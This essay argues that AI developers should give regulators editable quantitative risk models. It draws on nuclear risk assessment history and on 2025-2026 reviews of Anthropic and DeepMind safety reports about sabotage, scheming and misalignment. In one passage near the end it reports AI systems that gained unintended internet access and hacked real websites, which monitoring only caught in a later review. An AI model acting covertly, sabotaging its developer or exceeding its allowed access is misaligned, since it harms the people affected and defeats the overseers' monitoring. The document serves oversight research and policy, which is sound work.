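# Sharing explicit, editable risk models between AI developers and regulators

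## What an explicit risk model is and why some want regulators to receive one

An explicit risk model is a calculation that links a source of danger to the harm it might do and shows every scenario, number and formula used. Nuclear regulators have worked with such calculations since the 1970s. When developers of advanced AI systems judge whether a system could contribute to a catastrophe, they mostly write a prose report in which they cite test results and assign a rating such as "low". Some researchers now want developers to also give regulators a calculation that regulators can change and rerun.

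Take one claim in both forms. In prose it might read: "The risk that this AI system helps someone carry out a mass-casualty attack is low." As a calculation, with numbers invented for illustration, it might read:

- attempts per year by people using the AI system: 10
- chance that any one attempt succeeds: 1 in 10,000
- deaths if an attempt succeeds: 5,000

Multiplying the first two lines gives one successful attack in a thousand years, and multiplying all three gives five expected deaths a year. Someone who doubts the calculation can argue that 1 in 10,000 should be 1 in 500, which changes the result to one attack in fifty years and 100 expected deaths a year. The only possible reply to the sentence is that "low" seems wrong. A critic can also object that the calculation needs another line for attempts that would succeed without any AI system, because the developer's decision depends on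 the uplift, meaning the extra harm that access to the system causes. The numbers may still be wrong, but the two sides now know which one they disagree about. The risk analyst Paté-Cornell draws the same contrast between qualitative assessments, which generally yield adjectives such as "small", and quantitative ones, which compute the probability and consequences of each way to fail.

### Risk, safety cases and probabilistic risk assessment

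The usual definition of risk in this field comes from two engineers. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, held that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each line of the answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of *N* triplets:

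$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \ldots, N$

They disliked the common shorthand "probability times consequence" because a rare disaster and a frequent small loss can have the same product. The five deaths a year in the example above could mean five people every year, or 5,000 people once in a thousand years. Kaplan and Garrick therefore kept the full list of scenarios, sorted it by damage, and added up the probabilities starting from the worst. This gives a curve of the chance of suffering at least a given amount of harm. Where the probabilities are themselves uncertain, they wanted a family of such curves.

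Two of their distinctions matter for AI. A hazard is a source of danger, while risk includes the likelihood that the danger turns into damage. The ocean is the same hazard to a rowboat and a liner, but the risk of crossing it is much greater in the rowboat. They also distinguished frequency, which one can count over repeated trials, from probability, which they took to be a degree of belief. They saw a shortage of data as a reason to use probabilities, because without data there are no frequencies to count.

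They also addressed an objection to reactor studies. Critics had argued that no list of scenarios can be trusted, because every list is finite and the accident to fear is the one nobody thought of. They responded by adding a category called "other" and asking what probability it deserves, given that nothing in it has happened so far. This is a fair reply for a technology with a long record, but for an AI system released last month, the fact that no unlisted disaster has happened yet is very weak evidence that one is unlikely.

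In a safety case, a developer sets out step by step why the risk from using a system in a particular setting is acceptably low, and backs the steps with evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In the paper's illustrative sketch, the objective is to keep the yearly chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the AI system lacks the capabilities to do such harm, and the evidence includes test results and consultation with experts on where the capability limits should lie. The scope covers who can use the system and how much improvement the case allows for before the developer must write a new one. Reviewers look for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would invalidate a step in the argument if true.

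Reactor engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to list possible accident sequences and estimate the frequency and consequences of each. An event tree starts from one mishap, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree traces a failure back to its possible causes, joining them with "and" and "or" gates. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, give the example of two open valves side by side on a pipe. Both must fail before the line closes, so the two failures meet at an "and" gate. Suppose each valve fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, the line closes once in a million demands. But if a single maintenance mistake disables both valves once in 10,000 demands, the line closes about a hundred times as often as that estimate.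 Engineers call failures that share a cause in this way common-cause failures, and Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, gives the example of two pumps that both fail because a crew maintained them incorrectly.

A risk model can serve as evidence inside a safety case. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety case whose central claim is that the developer has identified, estimated and mitigated all key hazards. The risk model's scenarios and estimates support the claim that the hazards were identified and estimated, and tests or formal proofs may support the rest. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues has a numerical objective of one in ten million a year at the top and capability tests at the bottom. A risk model would fit between them, linking test scores to the objective.

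### What sharing a model would involve

"Shared" must mean that the regulator receives the working file, with its scenarios, its formulas, and the range and source of each input, rather than just a table of results. The file need not be published, since some inputs will be commercially sensitive or useful to an attacker. "Editable" means that the regulator's staff can replace an input, or add or delete a scenario, and get a new answer without asking the developer to run the model. "Adversarial review" means giving the file to people whose job is to look for changes that would alter the answer, and requiring the developer to respond to what they find. The first large PRA is the main precedent for the idea. It was public but fell well short on the other two requirements.

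### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear regulators also once described the probability of a severe accident in words rather than numbers. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for Congress that a worst-case reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and destroy $7 billion of property. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, called the probability "exceedingly low" and admitted that nobody knew the exact figure. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) explains that the agency accepted this uncertainty because its engineers counted on the containment building to hold in any radioactivity, however badly the core failed. In 1966, during reviews of large new reactors in Illinois and New York, experts recognised that a melting core might burn through its vessel and breach the containment. From then on, regulators had to argue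 that a severe accident was possible but too improbable to worry about.

That argument needs a probability, and earlier attempts to produce one had gone badly. For an update of the Brookhaven study in the mid-1960s, one contractor estimated that a major accident could happen as often as once in 500 years of reactor operation, while another method gave yearly odds between one in a hundred million and one in ten quadrillion. The AEC did not publish the update. In 1972 it recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to try again with fault trees. Stephen Hanauer, the agency's technical adviser, wondered whether they dared to start before they knew how. More than fifty people worked on the project for about three years and analysed two plants in detail. The AEC's successor as regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), issued the final report,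 the *Reactor Safety Study*, in October 1975. Most people call it by its number, WASH-1400.

The motives for the study were mixed. According to Wellock, the AEC's general manager hoped that it would bury the Brookhaven figures, and one commissioner added a section comparing reactors with cars, aeroplanes and elevators, which grew into the executive summary. Officials expected odds of about one in a million for a meltdown, but the 1974 draft put the overall accident probability at one in 17,000. It traced most of the risk to small pipe breaks, human error and common-cause failures, whereas designers had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. One result led directly to a repair. A check valve problem was the biggest contributor to meltdown risk in one reactor type, and Lewis and colleagues noted that by 1978 the affected plants had dealt with it.

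In its press release, however, the NRC called the overall risk "very low" and put the yearly chance that a person living near a reactor would die in an accident there at one in five billion. Congressman Morris Udall complained that the study left a misleading impression of certainty, and the NRC asked seven experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review it. The group included past critics and defenders of the study.

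Their 1978 report is more favourable than its reputation. Lewis and colleagues judged the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more widely. They credited the study with mapping many accident sequences, showing which mattered most, and providing the most complete picture of accident probabilities then available. Their complaints concerned what Rasmussen's team had done with the method:

- The ranges around the estimates were "greatly understated". The reviewers could not tell by how much, or whether the central estimates were too high or too low. They blamed thin data, the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures and some plainly wrong statistics.
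- They were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little risk as the study concluded.
- They found the text "inscrutable". A reader could hardly follow a calculation from start to finish, which crippled outside review, and the study team had evaded some valid criticisms.
- The executive summary described the contents poorly and played down the uncertainty.

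One member, Frank von Hippel, went further in a footnote, where he doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than operating experience alone had established.

In a policy statement of 18 January, the NRC (1979) accepted the findings. It withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall accident risk reliable. The same statement supported wider use of PRA in regulation, and the accompanying instructions allowed staff to use it to compare designs and rank accident sequences, provided that the study's probabilities were not the main basis for a decision. Even so, NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short account by the agency's historian, quotes an official who remembered a "chilling effect" on the staff, and includes a joke that PRA was dead for two months.

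On 28 March 1979 a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and drained coolant from the reactor. The control panel indicated that the valve had closed, the operators misjudged what was happening, and part of the core melted. This was a small loss of coolant made worse by human error, the kind of accident that Rasmussen's team had ranked high. Six months earlier, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulatory priorities did not reflect that ranking. Official inquiries called for more risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman was describing PRA as important to licensing, new designs and inspection priorities.

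Three Mile Island vindicated the study's list of scenarios, but it was much weaker evidence for the estimated probability, since one accident is compatible with a wide range of probabilities. Robert Budnitz had served on the Lewis panel and signed its critique of the study. Yet in a lecture forty years later, reported by Bartel, he said the study had missed no important accident sequence and had the frequencies "more or less right".

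### The proposal for AI, and the alternative

SaferAI, a research organisation that has also built risk models of AI-assisted cyber attacks, wants AI regulation to make the same change. Its researchers, Touzet and colleagues, argue that today's capability tests measure the hazard, and that a test score should be one input to a risk model, alongside who the attackers are, what they target and what defences they face. In one arrangement they sketch, regulators require developers to build scenario-based models, independent experts audit them, and the regulator compares the results with limits fixed in advance. They expect that decision-makers could then compare risks, see at which step of a scenario the AI system adds most, and revise the estimate as incidents and test results come in. They also warn against quantitative bias, the habit of trusting a figure because it looks precise.

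The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment has turned a similar idea into a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) asks assessors to trace pathways from an AI system's capabilities to harm in society, and to write down the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. Assessors calculate the likelihood of a harmful scenario by multiplying the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that the misuse leads to harm. They enter coarse ranges, often an order of magnitude wide, because the data don't support more precise estimates.

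Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems differ greatly from reactors. Nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as engineers can divide a power plant into valves and pumps, and an AI system may fail in ways its designers never mapped. This difference complicates citing WASH-1400 as a precedent. Lewis and colleagues endorsed its method where analysts had adequate data or enough expertise to make credible judgements. Where data were lacking, they advised using the trees to map accident sequences and stating the limits of knowledge, without pressing analysts to quantify what they could not, beyond rough bounds. AI is much closer to that situation than reactors were, even in 1978. On this reading, the nuclear case supports ranking AI scenarios and finding weak points, but gives much less support to estimating an overall yearly probability of catastrophe.

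The main alternative is to rely on safety cases that developers write. Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which the developer makes the argument, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator decides. They value this process because it is flexible and the people who know the system best do the work. Developers can use whatever evidence suits a particular AI system, which helps when the technology changes faster than any prescribed method. They acknowledge critics who think safety cases create false assurance, and they report that there is little empirical evidence that the approach works, though practitioners mostly believe it does.

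Touzet and colleagues go further, arguing that the writer of a safety case looks for the smallest body of evidence that credibly shows a system to be safe, and may replace a claim that nobody can test with a related one that somebody can. A convincing argument can then hide failures that nobody explored. This is a real weakness, but risk models share it, because a developer who wants a reassuring answer can leave a scenario out of a model as easily as out of a safety case. A firmer advantage of the risk model is that a reviewer can measure an objection. A defeater identifies a gap in a safety case, but a reviewer who changes an input to a risk model can also see whether the gap matters to the result.

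### What the evidence has to answer

Whether regulators should ask for these models depends partly on whether explicit models make errors easier to find. The evidence from WASH-1400 is mixed. Reviewers could identify individual faults, including a control-rod calculation that Lewis and colleagues called indefensible, but this took a panel of specialists a year, and many others could not understand the study because it was presented so unclearly. Writing the numbers down did not make errors easy to find when readers could not follow or rerun the calculations.

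Another worry is that a company could game the model, since a calculation with many inputs can be adjusted in many places and a tiny probability can look rigorous when it isn't. Wellock recounts a debate over reactors that fail to shut down after a routine disturbance, in which the manufacturer General Electric put the odds of such a failure at less than one in 400 trillion. Experts in three countries put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000, and Hanauer told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities". The company's figure was at least specific enough for critics to challenge. WASH-1400 points to a different weakness, because the worst of its slant was in the summary, while its calculation contradicted what officials expected.

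It is also unclear whether an explicit model settles disputes or only shows where people disagree. The argument over failed shutdowns went on for another fifteen years. For WASH-1400 as a whole, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* compared the Lewis findings with two earlier reviews for the Electric Power Research Institute and found general agreement on most issues. Lewis and colleagues had declined to say whether WASH-1400's probabilities were too high or too low. But the comparison concluded that the average was most likely too high by a factor of 12, and that the error ranges were too narrow by a factor of 13.

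## What outside reviewers found in the written safety arguments of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, outside reviewers of AI developers' written risk reports caught a misreported survey answer, showed that a central term had no definition, and found a route to harm that a developer had left out. They had much more trouble working out whether any of these faults was big enough to matter. The reports usually end in a word like "low" rather than a number, so reviewers can't correct them by a factor of 12, as analysts did with the *Reactor Safety Study*.

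Much of this work concerns Anthropic. Its most frequent reviewer is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) assessed the company's argument that its AI systems Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means an AI system using its access inside an organisation to tamper with that organisation's work or decisions. The following March, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on a newer system, Claude Opus 4.6. Both times, Anthropic showed METR an unredacted version of its report.

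### A survey of sixteen employees

In February 2026 Anthropic published a broader assessment, its *Risk Report* (2026). It was the first under version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk, and it covers all of Anthropic's AI systems, including those that only its staff can use. Anthropic rated four threats. It rated both sabotage and the production of known kinds of chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and the production of novel chemical or biological weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". It gave a "very low" rating to automated research and development, in which AI systems speed up a technical field so much that they upset the balance of power, or do catastrophic harm themselves if they also have dangerous goals.

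In May 2026 METR published its assessment of that last rating, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued, roughly, that Claude Opus 4.6 can't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, so it can't fully automate AI research. Since AI research is the field its staff understand best, and they treat it as an early indicator for other fields, Anthropic concluded that the system is not close to automating research in any dangerous field and that the risk is very low. Opus 4.6 had scored too well on most of the relevant tests for them to show its limits, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

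METR had much more information than the public. Anthropic gave a small METR team a supplement containing an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for faster AI research, and the survey questions, with details of how the company had followed up on the answers. The two organizations also shared a Slack channel. METR drew on material from its March review as well, including five passages missing from the public sabotage report and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR began on 6 March and delivered its final text on 27 April.

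The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 45%. METR pointed out that, based on these answers alone, the chance could be anything from 0% to 50%. The answers therefore don't justify a rating of "very low", however many employees agree.

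METR had other complaints about the survey. Its title named the capability level that the company was trying to rule in or out, and the table with the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which might have nudged people towards a reassuring answer. The sample was also small, at sixteen responses. METR's own randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had left it sceptical that people can judge such effects on their own work.

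METR's original review also objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. Five of the sixteen employees had first chosen an answer other than the lowest one. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, and afterwards wrote that none of the participants believed the system met the threshold. In correspondence, however, it told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question and "was clearly answering something different". An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50%, some of them after a follow-up conversation, and that one gave no direct answer. Readers of the public documents could have learned about the five dissenting answers, but not about the missing one.

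METR's most important objection was that Anthropic had considered only full automation. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of the research, progress could still accelerate enormously and lead to the dangers that Anthropic described. Even a perfect survey showing that Opus 4.6 can't replace a researcher would not have ruled this out. METR also wanted an argument for using AI research as the early indicator. It thought the assumption was probably right, but Anthropic had not compared AI research with biology or cybersecurity to see which field AI systems would automate first.

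METR agreed with the conclusion that the risk was "very low", but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it and would probably have disagreed given only the evidence in the report. It agreed because its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the research in question, and because the system had been in public use for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field. METR marked its agreement with one intermediate step, from "can't fully automate research" to "the risk is low", as uncertain.

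This verdict is more informative than a pass or a fail, but it would have been hard to reach in February. Months of uneventful public use are decent evidence that nobody has on the day of release. A regulator who had to decide then would have had only the survey and whatever tests outsiders had managed to run.

METR published two versions of its review. The original covers the Anthropic report as it stood on 27 April, while the update allows for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. METR dropped two complaints in the update. One was about the miscount, because METR expected Anthropic to say plainly that one person never gave a direct answer. The other, smaller complaint was that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when reporting the survey question about "modest" improvements to the surrounding software, which made the result sound slightly stronger than it was. In the update,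 METR no longer faulted how Anthropic presented its evidence, but it kept its main objections to the reasoning and still considered the evidence inadequate. METR advises readers to use the original.

METR grades its objections as minor, significant or critical. It graded both the miscount and the answer scale that stopped at 50% as "significant", though they affect the result very differently. Correcting the miscount changes sixteen reassuring answers into fifteen and a blank, while correcting the scale could reveal that the typical employee meant 1% or that they meant 45%, a 45-fold difference for anyone using the survey as an input to a risk model. METR graded the two faults under separate headings, one for clarity of information and one for reasoning, so it never claimed that they were equally serious. But a regulator who reads only the grades can't tell which correction to insist on.

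### A safety case with an undefined harm

A safety case ought to be easier to challenge than a survey, because its author has to set out the steps of the argument. Google DeepMind published one for its AI system Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the system cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people who each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They worked from published documents, except that DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

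The reviewers had prior commitments to particular methods. They used Assurance 2.0, which team member Robin Bloomfield had helped to devise. Henry Papadatos, who helped to conceive the project, also co-wrote SaferAI's proposal that developers should build quantitative risk models. A team with these commitments could be expected to notice that a hazard analysis was missing, but that does not make its criticisms wrong.

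Assurance 2.0 aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Under this approach, the author should either answer each doubt (or "defeater") that reviewers find, or assess the risk it leaves and explain why that risk is acceptable.

DeepMind's argument is short enough to write in symbols. Let *H* stand for "the system can cause severe harm by scheming", *S* for "it can act covertly as well as the most skilled humans", and *A* for "it has enough situational awareness", roughly meaning knowledge of itself and its circumstances. DeepMind then argues:

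$H \rightarrow (S \wedge A)$

$\neg S \vee \neg A$

$\therefore \neg H$

In words, severe harm would require both abilities, the system lacks at least one of them, and so it can't cause severe harm. The logic is valid, so a critic has to show that one of the two premises is doubtful or that the letters have no definite meaning. Barrett and colleagues challenged both premises and the meaning of the letters.

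The reviewers began with *H*. The safety case doesn't define "severe harm". In a separate paper, DeepMind had described it as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left society to decide which harms qualify. The reviewers couldn't test a claim about an unspecified amount of damage, so they defined it themselves as losses above a billion dollars, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.

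The term "the system" was almost as vague. DeepMind supplied no system model, which would describe the system's parts and how they fit together, so a reader can't tell whether the claim covers only the language model or also the tools, memory and safeguards around it. DeepMind said the case applied to "internal deployment", but that could mean a few research teams or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. A faulty system could do more damage in the second setting. The reviewers also couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used the document to decide on a release or had meant it as research. They found no account of what would make the case expire, even though it depends on the system lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are actively trying to improve.

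Their best-known examples concern the first premise. DeepMind supported it by comparison with human employees, claiming that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so that an AI system under similar oversight would need exceptional skill at concealment. The reviewers looked for cases where people had done great damage without concealing anything:

- On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. By one estimate it cost two billion dollars or more in the United Kingdom alone.
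- On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital put faulty code into service. Within 45 minutes the code had sent more than four million orders into the market, and the losses came to more than 460 million dollars.

In each case, someone had access to an important system and the ordinary controls failed to stop a bad change. The reviewers concluded that DeepMind had not shown that severe harm requires stealth at the level of the best humans.

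Only one of the two examples, CrowdStrike, meets the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which is a billion dollars. Knight Capital lost less than half that. Perhaps neither meets DeepMind's standard of significantly harming humanity. A defender of the safety case could add that both were accidents, whereas the case concerns an AI system acting on purpose. But the supporting claim as DeepMind wrote it would still fail, because a single large enough accident under ordinary oversight is enough to refute it. DeepMind didn't define how large the accident must be. If the safety case had set a threshold, such as one or ten billion dollars, anyone could have quickly checked the examples against it.

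For the second premise, DeepMind relied on tests in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had performed poorly. The reviewers asked of each body of evidence *E* whether one would expect it more if the claim *C* were true than if it were false. This comparison is the likelihood ratio:

$\dfrac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \neg C)}$

If the ratio is near 1, you learn almost nothing from the evidence. A poor score on tasks that don't resemble real work is weak evidence in this sense, because a system that could do the real work might get the same score. Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the system does badly on DeepMind's tasks, and weak support to the claim that it lacks the relevant abilities in real use. They too gave their judgements in words rather than numbers, because they thought the probabilities would be too subjective and the test results too closely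 related to combine.

Defeaters can enter an argument at different places, and the cases so far include an example of each. CrowdStrike contradicts a claim. METR's point about partial automation leaves Anthropic's claim standing but breaks the step from that claim to "low risk". The miscounted survey answer weakens a piece of evidence. None of these defeaters comes with an estimate of how much risk it adds, and when the risk is catastrophic, even an unlikely defeater can add a lot. The safety case literature gives an illustrative objective of less than one catastrophe in ten million years. Suppose a defeater has only a 1% chance of being right, but if it is right, the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. That doubt alone contributes 1 in 100,000 a year, which is a hundred times the objective.

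DeepMind had listed several defeaters itself but maintained that the case would still hold for the near future. Barrett and colleagues objected that it neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why that risk was acceptable. They held that nobody can accept the residual risk of a safety case with unmitigated defeaters. That standard is reasonable for a railway signal, but a regulator who applied it to AI would probably have to reject every system, because there will be open doubts about AI systems for a long time. To let some systems through, the regulator would need a way to tell a large doubt from a small one.

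The reviewers concluded that DeepMind had not shown Gemini 2.5 Pro to be safe by the standard they would expect for a deployment decision, though they did not conclude that the model is dangerous. They praised the company for publishing an argument more explicit than most, and attributed the gaps to the state of the field. They spent much of their four person-months producing things the document lacked, including a description of the system, a set of routes to harm and a judgement of how rigorous the evidence needed to be. They noted that with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked DeepMind for these items. Someone starting to build a risk model would also need a system description and a list of routes to harm.

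Barrett and colleagues also built three counter-cases, which are arguments for the opposite conclusion. In one, they argued that product tests can never be enough, and that reviewers must also examine how the organisation works, as they would in aviation or nuclear power. They warned that a safety case improves understanding of a risk only if the organisation treats it as a tool for that, and not as a "compliance deliverable".

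In its February report, Anthropic listed real-time filters among the protections against the use of its most capable system for chemical and biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in August that the filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, and it downgraded a safety verdict it had given in February. METR had not reviewed the weapons sections, and it might not have found the problem if it had, because an argument can look sound on paper while some of the traffic bypasses the filters it depends on. A risk model wouldn't detect this either, but if it had an input for "share of traffic that passes through the filters", somebody would at least have to find out the number or admit to guessing it.

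### A formula filled in with words

By August 2026 Anthropic had moved partway from prose to calculation. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for that month replaces the section on sabotage with one on "misalignment in high-stakes settings", which mainly covers an AI system called Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable one, "Model 2", that the company keeps for internal use. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, goes through the argument claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). He explains that the company defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that misaligned computations cause and safeguards fail to prevent. A computation is misaligned, roughly, if it could influence what the AI system does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for the system.

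Anthropic considers separately the misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose, and any harm that arrives by a route outside the eight it analysed. It divides what remains, the "covered" risk, into three parts:

- known misalignment, which the company has reason to think exists
- unknown pervasive misalignment, which would show up across a broad range of situations
- unknown context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss

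Each part is the product of the probability *P* that the misalignment occurs, the expected harm *H* if it does, and the fraction *U* of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. With the subscripts *k*, *p* and *c* for known, pervasive and context-dependent, the covered risk is:

$R_{\text{covered}} = P_k H_k U_k + P_p H_p U_p + P_c H_c U_c$

and the total is:

$R = R_{\text{covered}} + R_{\text{other routes}} + R_{\text{engineered}}$

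Mowshowitz calls this an "accounting identity" and doubts that it is useful, because nobody knows how to measure the quantities in it. Anthropic's claims put the following words in their place:

| Part of the covered risk | Probability | Expected harm | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Already likely, by definition | "Low" (Claim 2) | "Likely" (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | "Very unlikely" (Claim 3) | No rating | "Somewhat likely" (Claim 6) |
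| Unknown, context-dependent | No separate rating | "Low" (Claim 4) | "Likely" (Claim 5) |

Three other claims support the total. Claim 1 is that the AI systems are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to act against their developer's wishes without leaving signs. Claim 7 is that Anthropic has considered enough routes to harm. Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. Anthropic derived a rating of "very low" from the claims about covered risk, then raised it to "low" to allow for greater uncertainty. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as a reason for the increase.

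Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the result is under a limit of one in a million a year. Someone has to decide what "low" means, and it could plausibly mean anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. In that case, "low" times "low" is somewhere between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000. The limit falls in the middle of that range, so two officials could agree with every word Anthropic wrote, yet one could approve the system and the other refuse it.

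Adding risks together makes this problem worse, because there is no rule for whether three "very low" risks add up to a "very low" risk or a "low" one. A "low" harm also needs a unit, such as a number of deaths, a sum of money or an increase in the chance of some later disaster. In February Anthropic had been more specific, giving a 50% proportional increase in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as an example of the impact it worried about. A small fraction of a harm on that scale might still be unacceptable.

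The ratings also don't show change over time very well. Anthropic described the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 as "very low but not negligible" in 2025, and used the same phrase in February 2026 for Opus 4.6, a more capable system. The August rating is "low", which could mean that the risk had doubled since February or that it had grown a hundredfold.

Still, a critic can do more with this formula than with the February report, because it shows which words matter. If "somewhat likely to be mitigated" means about 60%, then about 40% of the harm from pervasive misalignment gets through. That part of the risk also has no rating for harm. Nearly all of the reassurance about pervasive misalignment must therefore come from Claim 3, that it is very unlikely to exist, and a reviewer with limited time should start there.

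Reviewers can also check whether the risk ratings are consistent with each other. The total harm is at least as large as the largest harm it includes. Mowshowitz noticed that Claim 8 rates engineered misalignment as "low", so the overall rating can't be better than "low". Anthropic presented the move from "very low" to "low" as caution about covered risk, but Claim 8 would have required that change anyway.

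His more interesting objection is to Claim 6. If pervasive misalignment exists and is still unknown, the company's checks have already missed something large, so it is odd to expect the same checks to limit the harm. Reactor engineers would call this a common-cause failure. Anthropic acknowledges a version of the problem, saying that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

With invented numbers one can see how much it might matter. Suppose there is a 95% chance that Claim 1 is true. In that case the probability of unknown pervasive misalignment is 1 in 1,000, and 10% of the resulting harm gets through. Suppose that in the other 5% of cases the probability is 1 in 10 and 90% of the harm gets through. Someone who averages each factor separately gets a probability of 0.00595 and an unmitigated fraction of 0.14, and multiplies them:

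$0.00595 \times 0.14 \approx 0.0008$

But the bad values occur together, so the right procedure is to multiply within each case and average afterwards:

$0.95 \times (0.001 \times 0.1) + 0.05 \times (0.1 \times 0.9) \approx 0.0046$

The correct figure is about five and a half times the other one, and almost all of it comes from the 5% of cases in which Claim 1 is false. The formula is fine if whoever fills it in estimates *U* for a world where the misalignment has occurred. Because the formula is filled in with words rather than numbers, a reader can't tell whether Anthropic did that.

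Anthropic's argument about mitigation depends heavily on its monitoring noticing at least one of many harmful attempts. Mowshowitz also pointed to an evaluation in which Anthropic's AI systems had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only through a retrospective review, which it began after similar events at OpenAI. This is a serious objection to "likely to be mitigated", but it isn't clear whether the phrase should change to "somewhat likely" or stay as it is. If Anthropic had written 90%, it would have had to defend the number against this evidence or lower it.

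He rejected Claims 6 and 7 and thought the arguments for Claim 4 were weak, but he still agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was "low". He and Anthropic may have had quite different risks in mind.

METR found something similar in its later work on the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) covered the section with the formula in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR had extensive non-public data as well as a private version of the report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the AI systems that Anthropic had in mid-July was low. It disagreed only about the company's own early warning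 threshold for automated research, finding it plausible that those systems had already crossed it.

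## Building the model: from scenarios to an estimate of harm

Anthropic's August formula needed probabilities and amounts of harm, and the company filled it in with words. SaferAI has worked out a procedure for filling in such formulas with numbers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

1. Choose scenarios.
2. Split each scenario into factors.
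3. Estimate the factors for a world without AI.
4. Pick measurable indicators of what an AI system can do.
5. Ask experts how an AI system with those abilities would change the factors.
6. Combine the answers into a range of yearly harm.

The group tried the method on cyber attacks first, because AI already adds to that risk and the harm is fairly easy to express in dollars. Murray, Quarks and colleagues built nine risk models and reported the results in December 2025 in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. SaferAI also intends the method for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control over an AI system, but does not claim that it works for slow, diffuse effects such as job losses.

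### Choosing scenarios and splitting them up

Each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The researchers ranked attackers using the research institute RAND's five-level scale, which runs from hobbyists at level 1 to the top units of the most capable states at level 5. They kept nine of about 560 possible combinations. They favoured attacks that already happen often, and excluded unrealistic pairings (such as a hobbyist against a well-guarded defence target), near-duplicates, and scenarios in which they didn't expect AI to make a noticeable difference.

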